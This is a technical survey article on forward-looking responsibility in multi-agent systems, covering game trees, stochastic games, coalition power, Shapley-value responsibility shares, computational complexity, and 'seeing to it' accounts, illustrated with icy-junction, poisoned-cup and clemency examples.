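# Forward-looking responsibility in multi-agent systems and Markov decision models

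## What it means to be responsible in advance

Forward-looking responsibility is an agent's responsibility for an outcome, usually a bad one, that has not happened and may never happen. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, robots or people act on the same environment, study it with mathematical models of games and of chance. They ask who could still prevent the outcome, how much blame an agent could incur by adopting a plan, and how an agent that can work these things out for itself should choose.

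Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two autonomous vehicles approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow, one heading west and the other north. Each can brake or not, and they crash if neither stops. The road is slippery, so the first vehicle fails to stop with probability 0.2 even when it brakes, and the second with probability 0.6. Both aim to get through quickly. Before either has acted, we can ask who would be responsible for a crash.

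After a crash, an investigator can assign backward-looking responsibility using a record of which vehicles braked and which slid. Before the crash, she can only consider what each vehicle can do, what it plans to do, and the odds. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two kinds of responsibility by tense: a group has forward-looking responsibility for a situation if it *is* able to avoid it, and backward-looking responsibility if it *was* able to. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of causal methods for checking software, loosely associates forward-looking notions with designing a system and backward-looking notions with inspecting it after something has gone wrong.

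### Duty, power and possible blame

Writers use "forward-looking responsibility" for at least three things, and the junction pulls them apart.

Being responsible in advance sometimes means having a duty. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent is responsible for caring for a child. This duty holds whether or not anything has gone wrong. Similarly, a rule of the road might oblige a northbound vehicle to give way at a junction. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) use "forward-looking responsibility" only in this sense, to mean an obligation to bring about or prevent some state of affairs.

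*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines forward responsibility in terms of power. Roughly, a group is forward responsible for an outcome if its members can together prevent it, whatever everyone else does, and no smaller group within it could. This doesn't imply fault, since nobody has acted yet. If two vehicles meet at a junction on a road so slippery that both may slide even if both brake, no group there can rule out a crash, so under this yes-or-no definition no one there is responsible in advance. That result is uncomfortable because braking clearly makes a crash less likely, and it is one reason to bring in probabilities.

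An agent choosing a plan may also worry about whether the plan could leave it to blame. Parker and colleagues call this check responsibility anticipation. The agent holds its own plan fixed, considers everything the others might do and every starting situation it cannot rule out, and checks whether it would be responsible in any of these cases by ordinary backward-looking standards. In their own junction example, which has no ice, a vehicle that plans to drive straight on anticipates responsibility for a collision because the other vehicle might drive on too, in which case waiting one step would have avoided the collision. Parker and colleagues class their work as backward-looking because the agent, though it checks before acting, is checking for blame that would be assigned afterwards. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) keeps the distinction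 between attributing responsibility and anticipating it, but replaces Parker and colleagues' fixed plans with strategies, which can react to events.

Two groups of researchers use "forward-looking" for different things, and one of them does not apply it to the calculation that most people would call looking ahead. It is simplest to use the term for both the power to prevent an outcome and the blame a plan could incur, because an agent can compute either before anyone moves, and to keep "duty" as a separate term. The game models describe what agents can do and what they know, but not what they ought to do, which comes from law, contract or morality.

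An agent's power still matters when an organisation assigns it duties. Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that an organisation can use the forward-looking analysis to check whether its agents have the abilities and resources they need to meet their responsibilities. It would be odd to make the second vehicle responsible for ensuring a safe junction, since it slides six times in ten.

Mu and Najib's measure falls between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. They call it backward and retrospective, but it depends only on the agents' strategies and the probabilities, not on whether a crash followed. A vehicle can therefore compute it before a possible crash, and the second half of their paper is about how agents that do this should choose their strategies.

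### Games and Markov models

An *extensive-form game* is a tree. At each branching point, either one player chooses a branch or Nature, which represents chance, picks one with fixed probabilities. A play is a path from the root to a leaf. Baier and colleagues label each leaf E if the event in question has occurred and ¬E if it has not, instead of using payoffs as economists usually do.

The smallest example is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and E is the event that the choices differ. In the game tree, player 1 moves at the root and player 2 at one of the two points below it, which gives four leaves, two of them labeled E. Player 2 does not know which of her two points she is at, so both belong to one *information set*, a set of positions that a player cannot tell apart and in which she must therefore act alike. If she could see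 player 1's choice, she could prevent E by matching it, but since she cannot, she is unable to rule out E on her own.

A tree puts the moves in order, so it is awkward for modelling agents who act at the same moment. In a *concurrent game*, all agents choose at once in each state, and their joint action determines the next state. Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate this with a king's cup of wine. Two visitors hold pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison, respectively, and two others hold pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Four grams of either substance are lethal, and a gram of one cancels a gram of the other. The visitors with poison first decide, independently, whether to drop their pills into the cup. Then the visitors with antidote do the same.

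Suppose both poison pills go in, so that the wine holds 4 grams of poison. The king lives only if exactly one of the other two drops an antidote pill. If neither does, the poison kills him, and if both do, their 8 grams of antidote leave an excess of 4 grams, which also kills him. Neither can work out the effect of dropping a pill without knowing what the other is doing at that moment.

On ice, the joint action determines only the probabilities of the next states. A concurrent game with this property is a *stochastic game*. Mu and Najib give the junction three states: the approach and two final states, a crash and a safe passage. A crash requires both vehicles to fail to stop, so its probability at the next step is as follows.

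| | Second vehicle brakes | Second vehicle does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle brakes** | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 |
| **First vehicle does not brake** | 0.6 | 1 |

A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation it may face. A *strategy profile* contains one strategy for every agent. A strategy is *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state. For example, "on the approach, brake with probability 0.9" is memoryless, but "brake if you slid last time" is memoryless only if the state includes the earlier slide. Mu and Najib assume memoryless strategies, as do Yazdanpanah and colleagues. Yazdanpanah and colleagues also require an agent to act the same way in states it cannot tell apart, as information sets do in a tree.

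A *coalition* is a set of agents acting together. Baier and colleagues let its members pool what they know, so the two penny players, as a coalition, can always make their coins match.

Now let the first vehicle brake with probability *x* and the second with probability *y*. The first fails to stop with probability 1 − 0.8*x*, the second with probability 1 − 0.4*y*, and the chance of a crash is

$$(1-0.8x)(1-0.4y).$$

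Mu and Najib do not print this formula, but it follows from their numbers, and it shows how the remaining models are related. If *y* is fixed at ½, only the first vehicle still has a choice. It faces a crash probability of 0.16 if it brakes and 0.8 if it does not, and weighs these against the time it saves. This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the one-agent case of a stochastic game, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. If *x* is fixed as well, no choice remains and the model is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. If *x* and *y* are both left as unknowns, it is a *parametric Markov chain*, whose transition probabilities are functions of parameters.

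In their main calculation, Mu and Najib turn the game into an MDP by fixing a coalition's strategies. They then solve the MDP to find the lowest crash probability that the remaining agents could still achieve. This works because agents who cooperate perfectly count as one decision-maker. When a single vehicle plans its own crossing, the same step assumes that *y* stays fixed.

A precise description of the outcome must also include its timing, which "a crash" leaves out. Researchers borrow the notation of *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for describing how a process unfolds over time. Mu and Najib write ◯ crash for a crash at the next step and ◇≤k crash for a crash within *k* steps. Parker and colleagues write G ¬collision for no collision at any point in a finite course of events.

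Another operator adds agents and probabilities. The formula ⟨A⟩P≤p[ψ] is true if coalition A has strategies that keep the probability of ψ at or below *p*, whatever the others do. The table above has the values needed to evaluate it for a crash within two steps. By braking, the first vehicle alone can keep the probability of a crash at or below 0.2. The second vehicle alone can only keep it at or below 0.6, and together they can keep it at or below 0.12.

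### Dividing one number among several agents

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a way to measure how much responsibility each agent bears. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's act. Each voter in an 11–0 election gets 1/6, because five others must switch sides before one vote becomes decisive. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it thinks possible before it acts, so blame is effectively a forward-looking measure.

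As Baier and colleagues note in their survey, the count records the smallest number of changes that would make an agent's act decisive, but not how many different sets of changes of that size would do so. An agent whose act could become decisive in many ways arguably has more influence than one whose act could become decisive in only one. Partly for this reason, much later work uses the *Shapley value*, which economists devised to divide a surplus fairly among the people who produced it.

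Start with a function *g* that gives each coalition *C* a number *g*(*C*), the amount its members achieve together. Line up all *n* agents in some order and let them join one at a time. Each newcomer changes the total by some amount, its marginal contribution. An agent's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders:

$$\mathrm{Sh}(i)=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(g(C\cup\{i\})-g(C)\bigr)$$

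*N* is the set of all agents, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *C* arrive before agent *i*. With two agents, the fraction is always ½. With three, it is ⅓ if *C* is empty or contains both other agents, and ⅙ if *C* contains only one of them.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. A snowplough and a gritting lorry can treat the junction overnight. The plough alone lowers the chance of a crash by 0.3, the lorry alone by 0.4, and the two together by 0.6, since some of their work overlaps. Then

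$$\mathrm{Sh}(\text{plough})=\tfrac12(0.3-0)+\tfrac12(0.6-0.4)=0.25$$

$$\mathrm{Sh}(\text{lorry})=\tfrac12(0.4-0)+\tfrac12(0.6-0.3)=0.35$$

and the two shares add up to 0.6. This is no accident of the numbers: Shapley values always sum to *g*(*N*) − *g*(∅), so the formula leaves nothing over and counts nothing twice.

The meaning of the shares depends on *g*. In their game-tree paper, Baier and colleagues set *g*(*C*) to 1 if *C* contains a responsible coalition and to 0 otherwise, so for forward responsibility the shares divide up a power. Mu and Najib let *g*(*C*) be the probability of the bad outcome when *C* keeps to its strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent it, so their shares divide up a probability. A share of 0.25 under one choice of *g* therefore can't be compared with a share of 0.25 under the other, and Baier and colleagues warn against comparing their values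 even between two models of the same type.

### What a limit could mean over a long run

An agent that can compute its responsibility in advance can also try to keep it under a limit. The meaning of such a limit is clear enough for a single crossing, but "bounded responsibility" could mean several things for a delivery vehicle that makes thousands of crossings.

Being responsible in advance could mean respecting a cap on the probability of avoidable harm. This is the probability of the harm under the chosen strategies minus the lowest probability that any strategies could have achieved. Two vehicles that both brake still crash with probability 0.12, so they cannot meet a cap of 0.1 on the crash probability itself. A cap of 0.1 on the avoidable part allows a crash probability of up to 0.22. But the avoidable probability is defined for the whole strategy profile, not for each agent. If the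 second vehicle always brakes and the first never does, the crash probability is 0.6 and the avoidable part is 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, so both vehicles violate the cap even though the second was careful.

A cap on the agent's own share avoids that. Mu and Najib's logic includes a formula for this cap, which is true when an agent's degree of responsibility under a given strategy profile is at most some number *d*. The cap is less effective when many agents contribute to the harm. If a hundred agents contribute equally to an avoidable 0.5 probability of harm, each has a share of 0.005. All of them meet a cap of 0.01, yet avoidable harm still happens half the time.

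The remaining possibility is to add up the responsibility the agent takes on at each decision and require that the sum never exceed a budget. The sum is not a probability, so it can go above 1. A vehicle that takes on 0.01 at every crossing always satisfies a per-crossing cap of 0.01, but it exhausts a budget of 1 after a hundred crossings. From then on it may take only actions that add no responsibility, if any exist. What the vehicle may do at crossing 101 therefore depends on what it did at the previous hundred. A memoryless strategy can use up the budget and then stop taking on responsibility only if the state includes the running total as well as the vehicle's position on the road.

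## Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

A cap or a budget must apply to some quantity. The simplest option measures only what agents could prevent, regardless of what they plan to do. Researchers first developed this measure for a single round of decisions, then for longer games, and then for agents with partial information.

### Minimal coalitions

*Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (Bulling and Dastani, 2013) defines responsibility for one round of a concurrent game and distinguishes two kinds of power. A coalition can *enforce* a result if it has a joint action that produces the result whatever everyone else does. It can *avoid* a result if it has a reply to each thing the others might do that prevents the result. In matching pennies, where the bad outcome is a mismatch, each player can avoid the mismatch because she can match either heads or tails. Neither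 can enforce a match, because she would have to pick a side without knowing the other's choice.

Bulling and Dastani call a coalition *weakly responsible* for an outcome if it can ensure that the outcome does not occur and no smaller coalition within it can. They call it *responsible* if it has this power and every other coalition with the power contains it. A game therefore has at most one responsible coalition for a given outcome, and often none.

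In Bulling and Dastani's example, two drivers will crash if both drive on, unless a relative of the second driver has poisoned him so that he cannot drive. Either driver can prevent the crash by waiting, and the relative can prevent it with the poison. Each of the three is therefore a weakly responsible coalition of one, and no coalition is responsible. The first driver and the relative do not count as a weakly responsible pair, because each can prevent the crash alone. Bulling and Dastani stress that their notion has no moral content, so a relative who does not use the poison is exactly as responsible for the crash as the two drivers. They call the notion neither forward-looking nor backward-looking because it implies neither a duty nor blame, though an agent can still compute it before anyone acts.

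Bulling and Dastani also compare members of a coalition by how hard they would be to replace. In another of their games, agents 1, 2 and 3 can together prevent an outcome, and so can agents 2 and 4. Both coalitions need agent 2, while agent 4 can replace agents 1 and 3. Bulling and Dastani only rank the agents. The Shapley value, which they do not calculate, would give agent 2 a share of 7/12, agent 4 a share of 3/12, and agents 1 and 3 a share of 1/12 each.

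Many outcomes take more than one round to prevent. As Yazdanpanah and colleagues recount, work on *distant responsibility* allowed coalitions to use multi-step strategies, though it still assumed that every agent knows everything about the system. With more time, smaller coalitions can prevent an outcome and so count as responsible for it. Suppose that three workers can each lay one sandbag an hour, that three bags will keep a flood out, and that nobody can take a bag away. If the water arrives in an hour, all three workers are needed to prevent the flood. If it arrives in two hours, any two can prevent it, and if it arrives in three, any one can.

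By symmetry, each worker's Shapley share is ⅓ in all three cases, even though a worker who needs no help has more power than one who needs two colleagues, because the shares only compare agents with one another. An alternative measure is 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible coalition to which the agent belongs, which gives ⅓, ½ and 1 as the deadline gets later. Baier and colleagues note that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would become this measure in a game.

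Yazdanpanah and colleagues then removed the assumption of perfect information by allowing only strategies in which an agent acts the same way in states it cannot tell apart. They call a group forward responsible for a set of bad states if its members can use such strategies to keep the system out of those states permanently, and no smaller group within it can.

The king's cup example shows the effect. The king dies after all four visitors drop their pills, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues ask which groups could have saved him. The visitor with 5 grams of antidote could have done so with any one of the others. He would withhold his own pill, and his partner would either withhold a poison pill or add the 3-gram antidote. The other three visitors could also have saved the king by adding the 3 grams of poison and withholding their other two pills, which leaves the wine harmless whether or not the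 5 grams of antidote are added. In each case, the group doesn't need to know what anyone outside it has done. The Shapley shares are ½ for the visitor with the 5-gram pill and ⅙ for each of the others. Yazdanpanah and colleagues take this to show that more power brings more responsibility, but a pill's weight is a poor guide to its holder's share, since the visitors with 1 gram and 3 grams of poison have equal shares.

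### Three definitions on a game tree

Baier and colleagues applied the idea to extensive-form games with chance moves. They assume *perfect recall*, which means that no player forgets what she has done or known. They determine what a coalition *C* can do by building a two-player game in which *C* is one player, all the other players together are the second, and Nature's moves are unchanged. They then define three kinds of responsibility for an event E.

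A coalition *C* is *forward responsible* for an outcome E if it has a strategy under which every possible play ends in ¬E, even when Nature's moves are unfavourable, and no smaller coalition within *C* has such a strategy.

Given a play that ended in E, a coalition *C* is *strategically backward responsible* for E if at some point in the play it could have switched to a strategy that guaranteed ¬E. The strategy must work from every state that *C* could not distinguish from the actual one, so *C* must have been able to know that it would work. Again, the definition requires that no smaller coalition had the same opportunity.

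*C* is *causally backward responsible* for E, given the play and everyone's strategies, if a different strategy for *C* would have led to ¬E while the other players kept to their strategies and chance events turned out the same way. *C* must again be minimal. It need not have known any of this at the time. Baier and colleagues prove that when they translate a causal model into a game, causal backward responsibility coincides with the "but for" test, which is met when the event would not have happened but for what *C* did.

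Suppose player 1 picks heads and player 2 picks tails in two-player matching pennies. Each is causally responsible for the mismatch, since either could have prevented it by picking the other side, but neither is strategically responsible on her own, because neither could have known which side to pick. The pair is strategically responsible, and it was forward responsible before either player chose.

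Forward responsibility is unusual because it does not require a bad outcome to occur. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues observe in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* that most definitions assign responsibility for an event only if it happens.

### From every bad ending back to the start

Baier and colleagues' main result, Theorem 3.7 in the full version of their paper, relates a coalition's power at the start to the responsibility it would bear at the end. In a game of perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible for E exactly when it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition for every play that ends in E, and no smaller coalition within it does.

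One direction of the theorem is easy. If *C* can guarantee ¬E from the start, then whenever E occurs, *C* could have prevented it at that point. Only some members of *C* may have been needed by the time things went wrong, so in the theorem *C* contains a responsible coalition but need not be one itself.

The other direction is harder to prove, because having a chance to prevent each bad ending does not obviously give *C* a single strategy that prevents them all. For each play that ends in E, take the first information set at which *C* could guarantee ¬E, along with a strategy that does so from there. Perfect recall ensures that, for any two such plays, these information sets are either identical or never reached in the same play. *C* can therefore combine the strategies without conflict. Every play that ends in E passes through one of these information sets, and following the combined strategy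 from there guarantees ¬E. So *C* could have guaranteed ¬E from the start.

The proof depends on how Baier and colleagues treat a coalition's knowledge. When they merge the members of *C* into one player, they also split its information sets. Two states remain indistinguishable to *C* only if they belonged to the same information set in the original game and *C*'s members had the same history of information and actions on the way to both.

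The paper gives an example in which the theorem fails without this step. Player 2 can see which of two states the game has reached, player 3 cannot, and preventing E requires player 3 to act differently in each. In any play that ends in E, some combination of moves by players 2 and 3 at the state player 2 saw would have prevented it, so the pair is strategically responsible for every such play. But if player 3 has to act without knowing what player 2 saw, she must do the same thing in both states and will be wrong in one of them. The pair therefore has no strategy that works from the start and is not forward responsible. If the coalition can use what player 2 saw, player 3's action can depend on it and the theorem holds again.

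Pooling the members' knowledge can make a coalition look more capable than it is. Players 2 and 3 count as able to prevent E even if player 2 cannot tell player 3 what she saw. Under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition, each member acts on her own information, so the same pair would not be forward responsible. Assuming pooled knowledge suits vehicles that share sensor readings by radio, but it overstates what two drivers can do when they cannot talk to each other.

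Yazdanpanah and colleagues also state a theorem that a group is backward responsible, given a history, exactly when it is forward responsible in one of the states on that history. The theorem needs a qualification, because their definition of backward responsibility rules out any group that contains a smaller group with the power to prevent the outcome anywhere on the history. Suppose one agent gives a key to another, who could then lock a door and prevent a theft but doesn't. Before the handover, the two agents together are forward responsible for the theft, and afterwards the second agent is forward responsible alone. By the theorem, both the pair and the second agent should be backward responsible, but the definition rules out the pair because the second agent could prevent the theft alone after the handover. The theorem holds if we check minimality separately in each state, as Yazdanpanah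 and colleagues do when they restate the definition in logic.

Baier and colleagues raise a different objection to Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition of backward responsibility, which requires the alternative strategy to work only from the actual state, not from every state that the group could not tell apart from it. In the tree for matching pennies, where player 1 moves at the root, this makes player 2 responsible for a mismatch but not player 1, although they chose independently and knew equally little. The order of moves in this tree is only a drawing convention, so it should not affect who is responsible.

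### Three-player matching pennies

Baier and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a game in which player 1 first chooses between mode A and mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 play matching pennies. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side. E is again a mismatch.

No single player can rule out E. Player 1 has no coin, player 2's choice has no effect in mode B, and player 3 would have to guess in mode A. Players 1 and 3 can rule it out if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies Nature's coin. Players 2 and 3 can also rule it out, by agreeing on heads in mode A and having player 3 copy Nature's coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 cannot, since player 3 is free to choose the wrong side in either mode. The forward responsible coalitions are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

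For the Shapley values, we need to know whose arrival, in each order, first gives the group the power to prevent E.

| Order of arrival | Player who completes a coalition |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Player 3 does so in four of the six orders and each of the other players in one, so the forward value is ⅔ for player 3 and ⅙ for each of the others. The measure based on the smallest coalition would give all three players ½, which would not reflect that player 3 belongs to both coalitions.

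Baier and colleagues give forward values only for the whole game, but we can apply their definition to the game that remains after player 1 moves. In mode A, players 2 and 3 face ordinary matching pennies, which they can win only together, so the values are 0, ½ and ½. In mode B, player 3 can win alone, so the values are 0, 0 and 1.

Baier and colleagues do compute backward values, and these differ from the forward ones in an instructive way.

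| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, at the start | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ |
| Forward, once player 1 has chosen A | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Forward, once player 1 has chosen B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic backward, after a mismatch in A | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ |
| Strategic backward, after a mismatch in B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1's forward value falls to 0 in both modes because player 1 has no moves left. If mode A ends in a mismatch, player 1 has a strategic backward value of ⅙, because players 1 and 3 could have prevented the mismatch through mode B. If mode B ends in a mismatch, player 3 could have prevented it alone, so the coalition {1, 3} is no longer minimal and player 1's backward value is 0.

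Causal responsibility again gives different values. Suppose player 1 chooses mode A, player 2 picks heads and player 3 picks tails, but player 3 would have copied Nature's coin in mode B. Any one of them could have prevented the mismatch by acting differently while the others kept to their strategies, so each has a causal responsibility of ⅓. In mode B, player 1 can also be causally responsible for a mismatch if players 2 and 3 would have made the same choice in mode A, although player 1 could not have relied on that when choosing.

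### How hard the values are to compute

An algorithm can decide whether a coalition is responsible in any of the three senses in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. For forward responsibility, Baier and colleagues turn the coalition's problem into a two-player zero-sum game in which the coalition's score is the probability of ¬E. The coalition can guarantee ¬E exactly when its score at equilibrium is 1, and known algorithms can find that score in polynomial time if players have perfect recall. To check minimality, they repeat the test with each member removed in turn. Removing one member at a time is enough because a larger coalition can do whatever a smaller one can, so a game with *n* players needs at most *n* + 1 tests.

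For strategic backward responsibility, each state on the play is tested, and an opponent chooses the starting point from the states the coalition could not distinguish from that state. For causal responsibility, the branches that the other players' strategies rule out are deleted, along with those that conflict with Nature's moves on the actual play.

An individual's share is harder to compute because it depends on many coalitions. Deciding whether it is above zero is a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here the proposed solution is a responsible coalition that includes the agent. Computing the share itself is in #P, the class of problems that involve counting such solutions. With 30 agents, the direct formula runs over 2²⁹ coalitions, or about 537 million, for each agent. These results are upper bounds, and Baier and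 colleagues do not rule out a faster method. In a game with many interchangeable agents, symmetry may eliminate most of the computation.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues' version of the problem is nominally harder. Checking whether a group is backward responsible is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can also call on a device that answers NP questions in a single step. Baier and colleagues count their polynomial-time result as an advantage, but the two running times are measured against different inputs. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the number of states in a graph whose states a process may revisit, while Baier and colleagues use the size of a tree that has a separate branch for every history. In such a tree, 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row produce 1,048,576 leaves, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree can still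 be far too slow for an agent that makes decisions over a long run.

### What a planning agent can do about it

An agent's forward responsibility depends on whether a strategy for preventing the outcome exists from its position in the game, regardless of which strategy it intends to follow. A driver who intends to brake and one who intends to speed through have the same forward responsibility if they are in the same position.

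An accident example from Baier and colleagues' paper shows how forward responsibility values change as agents act. Three victims need immediate help. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim or walk on. E is the death of at least one victim. Any three bystanders can prevent it, so each starts with a forward value of ¼. Suppose bystanders 1 and 3 help, while bystanders 2 and 4 walk on. Baier and colleagues give the forward values at the start and find bystander 4 alone strategically responsible at the end. The values in between follow from the same definition.

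| Position | Bystander 1 | Bystander 2 | Bystander 3 | Bystander 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| After 1 helps | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| After 2 walks on | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| After 3 helps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bystander 4's value rises from ¼ to 1 before she has done anything, and she could not have prevented the rise because only the other three were acting. If her value were capped at ½, she would exceed the cap just by arriving last. Player 3 in the penny game is in the same situation once player 1 has chosen mode B.

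Bystander 1's value falls to 0 when she helps, as it would have if she had walked on, because either way she has no further moves. If she had walked on, the other three would all have had to help, but their values would still have been ⅓ each. Forward responsibility therefore cannot be used to decide which action is better, because it measures only how much of the remaining power an agent has.

An agent can lower its forward responsibility only by reaching a position where its power to prevent the outcome matters less. It may have used up its moves, other agents may have gained enough power to prevent the outcome without it, or the outcome may have become impossible or unavoidable. Some of these positions are good for everyone and others are terrible. A strict cap on forward responsibility would also give an agent a reason to give up options or stay ignorant. A measure that rewards an agent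 for using its power well has to depend on the plan it adopts as well as on its position.

As in the icy junction example, the definition does not count improvements in the odds. Baier and colleagues describe a firing squad of ten in which exactly one rifle, chosen at random, holds a live bullet. Only all ten together can guarantee that the prisoner lives, so each has a forward value of 1/10. If one marksman refuses to fire while the other nine fire, the prisoner's chance of survival rises from 0 to 1/10, but no group of fewer than ten can guarantee survival.

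### Guaranteeing an outcome

The definitions so far are all based on the power to prevent an outcome. An agent can also be responsible for an outcome because it ensured that the outcome would happen, which philosophers of action call *seeing to it*. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) defines this kind of responsibility for game trees without chance or hidden information and treats it as separate from *counterfactual responsibility*. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome that occurs if, at some point in the game, it had a strategy to prevent that outcome whatever the other agents did.

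Shi's example is the case of Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana and petitioned for clemency in 2014. A state board had to either deny the petition or recommend clemency. The Governor could grant or refuse clemency only if the board recommended it.

Suppose the Board denies the petition and Beach stays in prison. The Board is not counterfactually responsible, because it could not have freed him by itself. Even if it had recommended clemency, the Governor could have refused. Yet the Board's denial kept Beach in prison. Two existing ideas of what it means to see to an outcome come close to capturing this. In the first, an agent sees to an outcome by following a strategy that guarantees it. But it would be odd to hold the Governor responsible for intending to refuse clemency when, because of the Board's denial, he never acted on that intention and nobody could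 observe it. In the second, an agent sees to an outcome by making the move that removes the last alternative. By that standard, even a doctor who leaves a patient in mortal danger for six days and cures him on the seventh has seen to the patient's recovery.

Shi combines parts of both. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it meets two conditions:

1. At every point along the path, including the start, the agent had a strategy that guaranteed the outcome.
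2. One of the agent's own moves turned the outcome from possible into certain.

The Board meets both conditions when it denies clemency. The Governor meets only the first, because he never moves, and the doctor meets only the second, because the patient might have died in the meantime. In *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, Shi and Naumov (2025) consider extending counterfactual responsibility to successive choices relatively straightforward, but they think neither existing version of "seeing to it" fully matches our intuitions about responsibility.

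Shi proves that neither seeing-to-it nor counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of the other, so a complete account needs both. Both are quick to compute. When no information is hidden, a program can work backwards from the leaves of the tree and mark every position from which an agent can guarantee a given result. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the length of the formula that describes the outcome.

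With two agents, at least one is responsible in one of these senses for any avoidable outcome. With more agents there can be a *responsibility gap*, in which an avoidable outcome occurs and no individual is responsible for it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) notes that these gaps are common in group decisions when individual responsibility depends on having had an alternative.

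Beach's case could have produced a responsibility gap. In December 2014, Montana's legislators received a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency without the Board. Suppose the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied Beach's petition. The Board would not have seen to Beach's imprisonment, because at the start the Legislature could still have bypassed it. Nor could the Legislature, the Board or the Governor have freed him alone. Shi asks who is responsible for the gap itself. Here the Legislature is, because passing the bill would have left the decision to the Governor, who would then have been responsible for the result. If nobody is responsible for a gap, that creates a higher-order gap, and we can ask the same question about it. Shi proves that a game with *m* possible outcomes has no gap of order *m* − 1 or higher, so this chain always ends.

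Baier and colleagues' definitions give a very different answer for the same course of events, though neither paper makes the calculation. The Governor could have freed Beach together with either the Legislature or the Board, but the Legislature and the Board could not have done so by themselves. Three-player matching pennies has the same pattern, so the strategic backward values are ⅙ each for the Legislature and the Board and ⅔ for the Governor. There is no gap, but the largest share falls on the one party that never had a chance to act. That is reasonable as a measure of power, since nobody could have freed Beach without the Governor, but it is hard to defend as a measure of blame.

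The two approaches would also guide the Board differently in the original procedure, before the bill. At the start, the Board and the Governor each have a forward value of ½ for Beach's staying in prison, because it takes both of them to free him. The Board's value falls to 0 if it recommends clemency, since the Governor can then free Beach alone, and also if it denies the petition, since then nobody can. Under Shi's definition, the Board is responsible for keeping Beach in prison if it denies the petition, but not if it recommends clemency.

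## Checking a plan for the responsibility it may bring

The Board can settle Beach's case with a single move, but most agents have to choose a longer plan whose results depend on what others do at the same time. Parker and colleagues developed responsibility anticipation for these agents, using a model without probabilities.

### Plans, starting states and outcomes

A state in the model is a set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "vehicle 1 has crossed". The agents move as in a concurrent game, and one of their actions is to do nothing. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of *k* actions that, unlike a strategy, does not change in response to events. A starting state and one plan for each agent determine exactly one *history*, the record of states and actions over the *k* steps.

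A table of next states would grow very quickly. With twenty yes-or-no facts and five agents who have three actions each, it would need 2²⁰ × 3⁵ rows, or about 255 million. Parker and colleagues instead write two formulas for each combination of agent, action and fact, one for when the action makes the fact true and one for when it makes it false. This takes 600 formulas in the same case. A formula can refer to what the other agents are doing at the same time, so "vehicle 1 drives on" can cause a collision only if vehicle 2 drives on too. If two actions would change a fact in opposite directions, the fact stays as it was.

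Every agent knows these rules but may be unsure of the starting state. Agent *i* considers a set *Sᵢ* of starting states possible, and this set always includes the actual one. The agent knows nothing about what the others intend, so it treats all their plans as possible.

Outcomes are formulas of *linear temporal logic over finite traces*, or LTLf, which describes finite sequences of states. Fφ means that φ holds at some point before the history ends, and Gφ means that it holds at every point. Two further operators express "at the next step" and "until". Because every history ends after *k* steps, F collision is true only if the vehicles collide within those steps, and FG lifted is true exactly when something is lifted in the last state.

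### Three forms of responsibility

In a history where φ has happened, an agent is *actively responsible* for φ if its own plan guaranteed φ whatever the others did, and some joint plan from the same starting state would have avoided φ. The second condition excludes unavoidable outcomes, such as the sunrise. An agent is *passively responsible* for φ in such a history if it could have avoided φ by following a different plan while the others kept to theirs.

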